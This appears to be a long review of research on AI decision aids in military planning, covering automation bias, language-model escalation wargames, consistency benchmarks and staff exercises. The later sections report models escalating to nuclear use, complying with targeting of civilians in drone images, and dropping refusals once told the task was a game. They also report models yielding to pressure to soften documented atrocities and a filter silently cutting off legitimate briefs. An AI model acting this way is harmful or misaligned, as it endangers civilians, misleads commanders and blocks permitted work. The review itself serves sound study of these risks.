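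### Soldiers who ignored or distrusted the machine

Two other military experiments found little sign of automation bias. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 test of 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet watched 12 short films in the role of a remote weapon's gunner and decided whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. In some films, labels like those of an AI vision system named the objects on screen, correctly or incorrectly. The cadets were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

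Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference, though with 81 cadets the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw, partly because the briefing had warned them that the labels could be wrong. The warning is probably not the whole explanation, because the students in the 1999 experiment were also warned and still followed bad instructions. Workload may explain some of the difference, since the students had several tasks at once, while the Australian cadets had one person to watch for about 20 seconds. An officer in a busy headquarters has a workload more like the students'.

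The largest military experiment is the Israeli study *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the machine, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

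The finding matters because it comes from serving personnel using a realistic screen, but it mainly shows which source people preferred. Over-reliance and under-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them, depend on whether the advice was correct. A difference in approval rates therefore reveals neither unless the researchers also know which strikes were justified. Participants could have trusted the human officers too much, the machine too little, or both too much.

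Reluctance to approve each recommendation also does not guarantee fewer strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the human-led process's targets but only 40% of the AI system's, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the first and 7,300 from the second.

### What officers say they trust

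Researchers have asked officers directly about their trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in October 2023 at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. Respondents rated invented examples of AI-enabled military technologies in a large war. As in any conjoint experiment, the examples' features varied at random so that the researcher could estimate how much each feature mattered. According to an essay for the Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

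The number of civilian deaths affected the officers' trust in AI the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest number of deaths lowered average trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest number. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with people. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes.

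These officers were evidently not ready to defer to any machine. But the survey described technologies in general, on the ground, in the air or in space, rather than an aid that recommends a particular target to an officer. It also included the number of civilians who had died, whereas an officer deciding on a strike has only an estimate, possibly from the same software that recommended the strike.

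In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Robert Sparrow study the same generation and question the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Kahn and colleagues cite Lushenko and Sparrow's work as evidence that military respondents can trust AI in theory and still hold conservative views on its proper use and oversight.

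People may also support a technology they do not trust. In 2023 Sarah Kreps, Lushenko and two colleagues named this the "trust paradox" after a survey experiment in which Americans were more willing to see AI used than to trust it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls the same gap among officers a serious problem. A commander might therefore approve an aid for the whole headquarters while privately doubting its advice, and subordinates could take the approval as a sign that the advice is sound.

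### Why stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour

People can use a machine in ways that differ sharply from what they say about it. In one simulator study described in Aviation Today, airline-style cockpits displayed a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could check, but almost all the pilots shut the engine down. The same pilots later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

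The West Point data show a similar gap. Far more civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. But across the two groups combined, these opinions did not predict who would follow the AI's wrong advice.

To find out whether its officers rely too heavily on an aid, a headquarters therefore has to test them rather than give them a questionnaire. It has to give them some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many they accept. It also has to count the correct ones they reject, or it may mistake general suspicion for good judgement.

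### What reduces over-reliance

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from students, pilots and the general public, so it is a better guide to which measures help than to how much they would help in a headquarters.

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** In both aircraft experiments, every participant gave an answer before the advice appeared. This gives people something to compare the advice with and makes it obvious when they have changed their minds. The low rate of over-reliance at West Point may partly reflect this design. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so we don't know how much answering first helps. Analysts who use Maven, by contrast, see imagery with the software's boxes already drawn. A staff could hide the boxes for the most consequential targets until an analyst has recorded a view. This would take time, and some analysts would defend a poor first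 guess because they had written it down.

Explanations of AI advice can help people find a mistake, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a study of AI advice in fact-checking, notes that earlier findings on how explanations affect reliance conflict. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, favours designs that make people question the output and check it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

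In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information removed the gap between approval of human and machine recommendations. That would be an improvement if the extra approvals went to sound recommendations. Suppose an aid is right 90 times in 100, and officers accept 70% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that an explanation raises these rates to 80% and 35%. Officers would then accept nine more right recommendations and 1.5 more wrong ones per 100. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than six times the harm of rejecting a right one, the explanation makes matters worse.

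*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, telling people how uncertain a model was helped them notice unreliable advice, think more deliberately and rely on the model less when it was wrong. Most of these experiments used numerical scores or phrases such as "I'm not sure but...". Explaining *why* the model is uncertain may work better, because it can direct the reader to an inconsistency in the evidence. Both approaches require the aid to be calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

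Using a language model can also change how much confidence people have in it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who requested or received a model's advice had more confidence in the model afterward than people who did not. Those who chose to decline the advice gained more confidence in themselves. A staff's growing confidence in its aid is therefore weak evidence that the aid is good, since some of that confidence may come from using it.

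**Training.** In another simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Learning to question a recommendation evidently does not teach people to look for what the aid missed, so a staff would need a separate habit, such as searching a sample of imagery in which the aid flagged nothing.

In the same experiment, two-person crews made no fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. Having a second officer sign off after looking at the same screen is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Giving that officer a different source of information, or the task of arguing against the recommendation, might help more. Heng proposes such challenge functions, along with education and audit trails, but does not measure their effect.

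**Accountability.** Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making airline pilots accountable for their performance would reduce their errors with automation, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Similarly, making a named person answer for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, as has been proposed, would settle whom to hold responsible afterwards but might not make that person check the target more carefully.

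Any of these measures can also go too far. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how U.S. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick when launching from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, they must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. Training these pilots to distrust automation in general would put them in danger.

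## Tests of language models in military scenarios

In most of the experiments on cadets and soldiers, the researchers wrote the machine's advice themselves and decided when it would be wrong. Other researchers have examined what language models recommend for military problems. Most of this work concerns escalation, the move to a higher level of threat or violence in a crisis. Some of it tests whether models can do a staff's planning. Hardly any of it measures how accurately a model states its uncertainty, or how easily a senior officer can get it to change its advice.

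### The first escalation studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with one model playing all eight in each run. Every day, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

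"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" measured escalation by giving each action points: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model's average score was higher at the end than at the start in every scenario, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 escalated the most. In the neutral scenario its score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (the paper mistakenly says 256%).

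Safety training made a large difference. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7% of actions for a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The neutral scenario was not entirely neutral, because the prompts gave some countries the goal of changing the world order.

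*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts worked in 48 teams to advise the American president in a fictional confrontation between a U.S. carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams, in 80 games per set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were no closer to expert judgement.

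This study resembles staff work more than most, because the players made recommendations and the president decided. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. When the researchers added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese vessels. It may have given the crews' safety more weight than restraint, as the order of the list implied it should. Even so, a commander who mentions restraint in a statement of intent would not expect more aggressive advice as a result.

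In the simulated team discussions, players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt required discussion. Describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the team's choices. A staff could not have used these models to rehearse an argument among its officers.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

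In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne points out that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other differences between scenarios.

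*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers asked eight models to recommend an option to a named state. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. Models recommended threats more often, in up to 22% of answers.

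GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave models many chances to use them. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), so the number of turns probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Payne's models also faced an opponent who hit back, and they could lose.

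Models also showed restraint in other tests with a simpler format. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) described crises in terms of either gains or losses. Models took more risks when the wording stressed losses, but they chose the most escalatory option only once in more than 700 decisions. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two nuclear powers played by AI, and they write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they don't know the answer to the title's question.

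### Why a simulated head of state is weak evidence about an adviser

Payne's prompts gave the models characters to play. The prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool". In one scenario, the rising power's instructions included a warning that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that warning when it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Some of the aggression therefore came from the prompts. A decision aid in a headquarters would normally have no such character, though its software might contain other instructions that shape its advice.

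An adviser's job also differs from that of a leader in the game, who had to act on every turn and won by gaining ground or forcing the other side to collapse. An adviser can report that the evidence is limited, propose a reconnaissance flight or object to the plan, but players could do none of these in the game. A person also reads the advice before acting on it, so researchers would have to observe what commanders do after reading an escalatory recommendation to learn whether it makes a war worse.

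The games may still be relevant to drafting options, which is one part of staff work. A model that never concedes anything when playing a leader might also leave withdrawal out of the courses of action it drafts for a commander, who cannot choose an option that nobody presents. Payne did not test this. Jensen and colleagues came closer when they let models reject the listed options and propose their own. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers in escalation scenarios. Across all topics, the models' proposals mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

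### Whether the same question gets the same advice

Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words should get similar advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested this with five models that answered in their own words. Software that compares the meaning of texts measured how much the answers differed. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change the advice more than the ordinary randomness in a model's choice of words did. Some of the recommended courses of action had little or nothing in common.

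A similarity score is a rough measure, since "hold the bridge" and "blow the bridge" may score as similar. Fixed answer options avoid this problem. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to a prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and the models varied widely.

| Model | Prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
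| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The "nuclear" answers in the table include threats. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may have caused some of the disagreement, but no position in the list received many more answers than the others.

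A commander who asks once sees only one of these answers. Of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, 78% came from prompts that also produced non-nuclear answers, so a second query might well have produced different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee good advice. A buyer could lower the randomness setting to make the answers more uniform, but this would only hide how close the model had come to recommending something else.

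The advice also depended on which country asked for it. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. Differences due to language are harder to justify. They report that in earlier work some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, an effect that gave *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) its title. Two allied headquarters could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis in different languages and receive conflicting advice.

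### Drafting and predicting battles

*WARBENCH* (2026) reports that tests of military planning software have mostly scored tactical success, and warns against rewarding only enemy casualties or captured ground. A plan could score well on both measures and still be unlawful.

In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's AIP, a commercial AI platform, to draft courses of action for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. They further trained a model on military manuals and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The model showed promise in some scenarios, but it had trouble interpreting data and gave inconsistent outputs. Its most notable weakness was graphics, a serious gap because planners put much of a battalion's plan on a map. The abstract gives no scores, so it is unclear from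 the abstract how often a planner would have had to correct a draft.

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) reports scores from a test of three models and six military officers on ten battle scenarios with names and dates removed. The officers were two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels.

For each scenario, the researchers listed about 30 facts about what happened and why. They scored each answer by F1, which combines the share of listed facts it included with the share of its assertions that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.874), OpenAI's o3 (0.865) and DeepSeek R1 (0.806). The two colonels averaged 0.879 and the two second lieutenants 0.848.

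These scores are weak evidence that models reason like officers. The scenarios came from a website for miniature wargames, and at least one of the "historical" battles, between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany in 1977, never took place, so its facts can only reflect what a game designer or researcher thought would happen. Every participant also named the right winner in all ten cases, so the winner question could not be used to tell good judgement from bad.

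The team ran each model five times but scored only the fifth run. The paper says in one place that they fixed this choice in advance, and in another that they selected the fifth run because its reasoning was the most complete. Selecting it for that reason would favour the models. With six officers and no significance tests, the gap of 0.019 between the best officer and the best model is little evidence of a real difference.

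### Mission analysis from a full set of documents

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task. It gave twenty models the documents a planning staff would receive, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, and asked for a mission analysis of at most 3,000 words. Each of the ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, some of which contained unconfirmed reports or conflicting figures. Each model wrote at least three briefs per crisis, and another language model graded them against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

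The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58% of the requirements stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. The briefs were worst at identifying what information the commander still needed, meeting 31% of the requirements of that kind. Using more computation did not reliably improve the results.

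About 60% of the failures were plain omissions. One set of documents named seven partner governments, and a brief by Claude Opus 5 reduced them to "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, so a busy officer would have no reason to question it, but a planner could not use it to arrange bases or overflight. The researchers had no briefs written by people, so they could not tell how a human staff would score.

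The benchmark also counted mistakes, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact, and found three to five in every brief. This count may be too high. In a sample of 22 verdicts on the most serious mistakes, the grading model found the mistake in 10 cases, while a majority of four human planners found it in 2. The paper attributes the low agreement to confusing wording, which the team corrected in 13 items before the main test.

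### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

None of these studies measures calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, on a staff task. Calibration scores from general-knowledge questions would be a poor substitute, because those questions rarely involve an enemy who plants false evidence or a report that repeats an older one.

Payne's games contain some of the necessary data, since the models attached a confidence level to each forecast. On a scale that ran up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages don't show whether the confident forecasts were right more often, but Payne has published the results, so other researchers could check.

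The games also show that a model can express doubt without acting on it. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. An aid that did this would satisfy a rule requiring it to acknowledge uncertainty without making its recommendation more cautious.

Agreement between repeated answers can't replace calibration. If a database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, a model relying on that database may call the clinic a barracks five times out of five.

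### Whether advice bends to the user

None of the military studies tests sycophancy directly by telling a model which plan a senior officer prefers and checking whether its advice changes. Jensen and colleagues came close, but they included an official's opinion in every arms-control and proliferation prompt, so they could not measure its effect.

The closest evidence concerns civilian users asking about wars. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested how models describe documented atrocities when users press for "both sides". Failure rates rose from 13–20% in most configurations to 87–100% in the five most affected. In one scenario, a user asked Grok 4 to remove the word "genocide" from the opening of a summary about Srebrenica and present the matter as an open question. The results show that mild pressure can make models abandon well-documented facts. However, these users wanted balance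 and had no authority over the model, so it remains unclear how a model would respond to a general who has already chosen a plan.

Models may also be too willing to do the task itself. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), researchers asked recent models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Those that refused complied once the researchers made them think it was a game. Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning included the words "Must not overthink safety" when it saw people lying on the ground after an earlier report.

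Safeguards can also stop legitimate work. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four of five for another. The briefs ended mid-sentence with no refusal message, so an officer who received one could not tell whether the model had refused or the software had crashed.

### What limits all of these tests

Most of the tests use short written scenarios. MA-Bench's document sets and Vals AI's images are exceptions, but neither reproduces a headquarters where reports keep arriving and officers ask follow-up questions.

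Small changes to a prompt can also change the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave more aggressive advice in the Taiwan scenario when they first wrote out a team discussion. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points. A military decision aid has its own instructions, documents and tools, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that people will use.

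Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish that a model is safe for strategic wargames, and that open-ended games are useful for now as stress tests. On this view, a buyer can reject an aid for failing a game but cannot approve it only for passing one.

Developers replace models faster than researchers can study them. Payne's February paper and the August nuclear benchmark both tested GPT-5.2. By October, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra, which scored well above GPT-5.4 on mission analysis. That improvement doesn't show whether the newer model is also less likely to recommend a nuclear threat, so a buyer would have to run the escalation tests again.

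## Trials of AI planning tools in staff exercises

In a staff exercise, officers can question a planning tool, edit its plans or ignore it, which desk tests of language models do not allow. The American armed forces have described about a dozen trials of this kind since 2024. The table lists the main ones, along with an earlier laboratory test of COA-GPT, an Army planning tool.

| Trial | Tool | Compared with | Who or what judged quality |
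|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, September 2025 | Tools from six companies and one in-house team | Operators planning without AI | The Air Force |
| COA-GPT, 2024 | GPT-4 | One human expert and older AI methods | A game score |
| Army staff college, mission analysis | Language models on a Palantir platform | A staff of 14 students | No independent judge named |
| Army staff college, wargame | A similar language model | No other staff | The staff taking part |
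| Army War College, July 2025 | Donovan, which ran GPT-4o | No comparison reported | The researchers who watched |
| Marine staff college, 2024–2025 | A language-model tool | No comparison reported | Students, in surveys |
| 101st Airborne brigade, April 2026 | Language models for each staff section | No comparison reported | The brigade's commander |

Only the first three trials in the table compared the tool with people doing the same job, and only the COA-GPT study used a score that did not depend on someone's opinion of the plan. In a paper on wargaming, Scale AI, the company that makes Donovan, says that such experiments are "weakly instrumented" and yield too little comparative evidence. The table supports this criticism, although Scale AI would profit from more of them.

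### The Air Force's planning sprints

The Air Force experiment, DASH-3, was the third in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. At these events in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled Navy ship.

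The results, which the Air Force released in January 2026, favoured the AI tools. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the tools could produce plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

The 48% figure is weak evidence of how a practised staff would plan a familiar strike. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, explained the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour. The operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand and worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. One operator was an enlisted airman with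 two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

The 97% figure also needs careful interpretation. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use, so the result is partly due to its staff's work. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. Neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans the Air Force judged. Luck may also explain some of the winner's lead in a single contest.

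DASH-3 may not have tested for a fault that appeared in the previous sprint, DASH-2. In DASH-2 the tools matched weapons to targets and produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. In DASH-3 the organisers introduced weather by hand, as events such as a closed airfield, so the tools may never have had to check for cloud over a target.

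*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official release by Henley, put the accuracy of the DASH-2 software "on par with human performance". This is consistent with Claude's remarks if people also made many mistakes. The release also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. According to the release, 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. A set of 300 options would contain 90 invalid ones at 70% validity and 30 at 90%. An officer with three minutes per problem cannot read 300 options, so the software's ranking would determine which ones the officer saw.

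Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The tools performed one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's planning model requires for an executable plan.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in an experiment called MASH. One tool proposed actions against a target, another ranked the available weapons, and a third added the supporting forces. Errors can build up in such a chain. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

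Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes one officer as saying that the crew completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. The crew had also had a week's practice, so the tool may not explain all of the improvement. By July the Air Force had not finished analysing the data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and the early results concerned speed and the number of options.

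In a further sprint, reported in September, the rules of engagement changed during play. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems would better test whether a tool hands a question back when it should, although the official account gives no scores.

### COA-GPT from a video game to the desert

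Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested COA-GPT, a planning tool from the Army Research Laboratory, in a military version of the video game StarCraft II, using two models from the GPT-4 family. The tool had to get 16 friendly units across a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that died or retreated over a bridge.

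The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The tool's scores rose after the researchers gave it two corrections standardised for the experiment. One was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the other specified how to divide the remaining force, so the result partly reflects the researchers' own tactics.

COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than the expert did. The tool gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert could change orders throughout the battle, which may explain much of the difference. The scoring partly hides these losses because one destroyed enemy unit cancels out one lost friendly unit, an exchange a commander might refuse. The enemy units mostly held fixed positions, so the study did not test the plans against an opponent who adapts.

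In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment in the California desert. Users could now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. In the U.S. Army article *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the laboratory says the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but describes it as an experimental testbed. The article appeared five days before the exercise ended and gives no results, so it does not show whether the plans still lose more lives than an expert's.

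### Mission analysis and wargaming at the Army's staff college

The Command and General Staff College in Kansas ran the closest comparison between a human staff and an AI-assisted one. Thad Weist, an instructor, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, describe it in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did a mission analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others built AI agents, which are language models with their own instructions and documents, on Palantir's Vantage platform.

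The 14 students took about five hours (the times listed add up to five and a half), or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents.

Quality is harder to assess. Weist and Kepley rated the AI brief by its "equivalence" to the human one, with 100% meaning an exact match. It scored 60%, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The part on terrain and the enemy scored only 30%, because the agent could describe a map but not draw one. Because this method treats the human brief as correct, an AI brief would score higher for repeating the students' mistakes than for correcting them.

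The AI brief also lacked risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in their instructions. Commanders need these assessments to decide how much risk to accept. The agent that assembled the slides received only the other agents' summaries, so it could not have caught the omission by checking the original orders. In a similar chain, the last agent should have access to the source documents.

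In a related trial, Weist, Kepley and Major Braxton Musgrove used an agent to umpire a wargame. They report in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* that when the staff described every friendly action in detail, the agent consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to intervene. The staff found the results more realistic when an agent received only the main effort and key tasks.

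This fault is worrying in a tool for testing plans. A staff usually knows its own plan in detail and the enemy's only in outline, so its natural way of describing a battle could produce results that favor its own plan. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise at the college in which staff groups met to validate the AI's predictions of enemy reactions. That check could catch the fault if someone in the group knows the enemy well enough to argue the enemy's side.

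### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame about the Pacific in which a team of officers took a plan from Donovan, an AI planning tool. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. Once they permitted it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources.

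Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan was flawed. One still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the plan had anchored the team's thinking, delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

This is the clearest example in these trials of officers sticking with a machine's bad plan, but it rests largely on one remark in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Officers can also become attached to a colleague's first draft, and the researchers report no comparison team that started from an equally flawed human plan.

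In another exercise that month, by contrast, junior strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. Groups can evidently move away from an AI's first suggestion, at least when they have time to argue.

### When Marine students turned to the tool

The officers in the Pacific game asked for a whole plan, but students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College were more selective. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises there in the 2024–2025 academic year in which a small number of students had a language-model tool. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that these students used it mostly at the beginning, particularly in mission analysis.

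Students used the AI tool more when working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when playing a logistics or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they felt less need for it and often found its answers redundant. Students also tended to settle questions by talking to one another.

People sensibly use the tool most on subjects they know least, but those are also the subjects on which they are least able to check its answers. An artillery officer who would spot an impossible firing position might accept an impossible fuel plan. The staff should therefore send any answer outside the user's field to someone who knows the subject. The Marine trial did not measure the quality of the plans, so it cannot show how often students accepted bad answers.

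Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring planning teams to consider AI output at set points, including the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment. This would increase use of the tool in the later steps, but there is only weak evidence that it would improve the plans. The students who kept using the tool into those steps rated its answers more highly, but they may have been the ones who liked it or had learned to use it well.

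### The brigade that kept AI out of its courses of action

In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models under more realistic pressure, in a practice battle against the resident opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Each staff section had its own chatbot, which the brigade had trained on military doctrine.

One Army air assault brigade did not use AI tools to develop courses of action. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. Bell thought this work needed a skilled staff, although AI might help test courses of action that people had drawn up.

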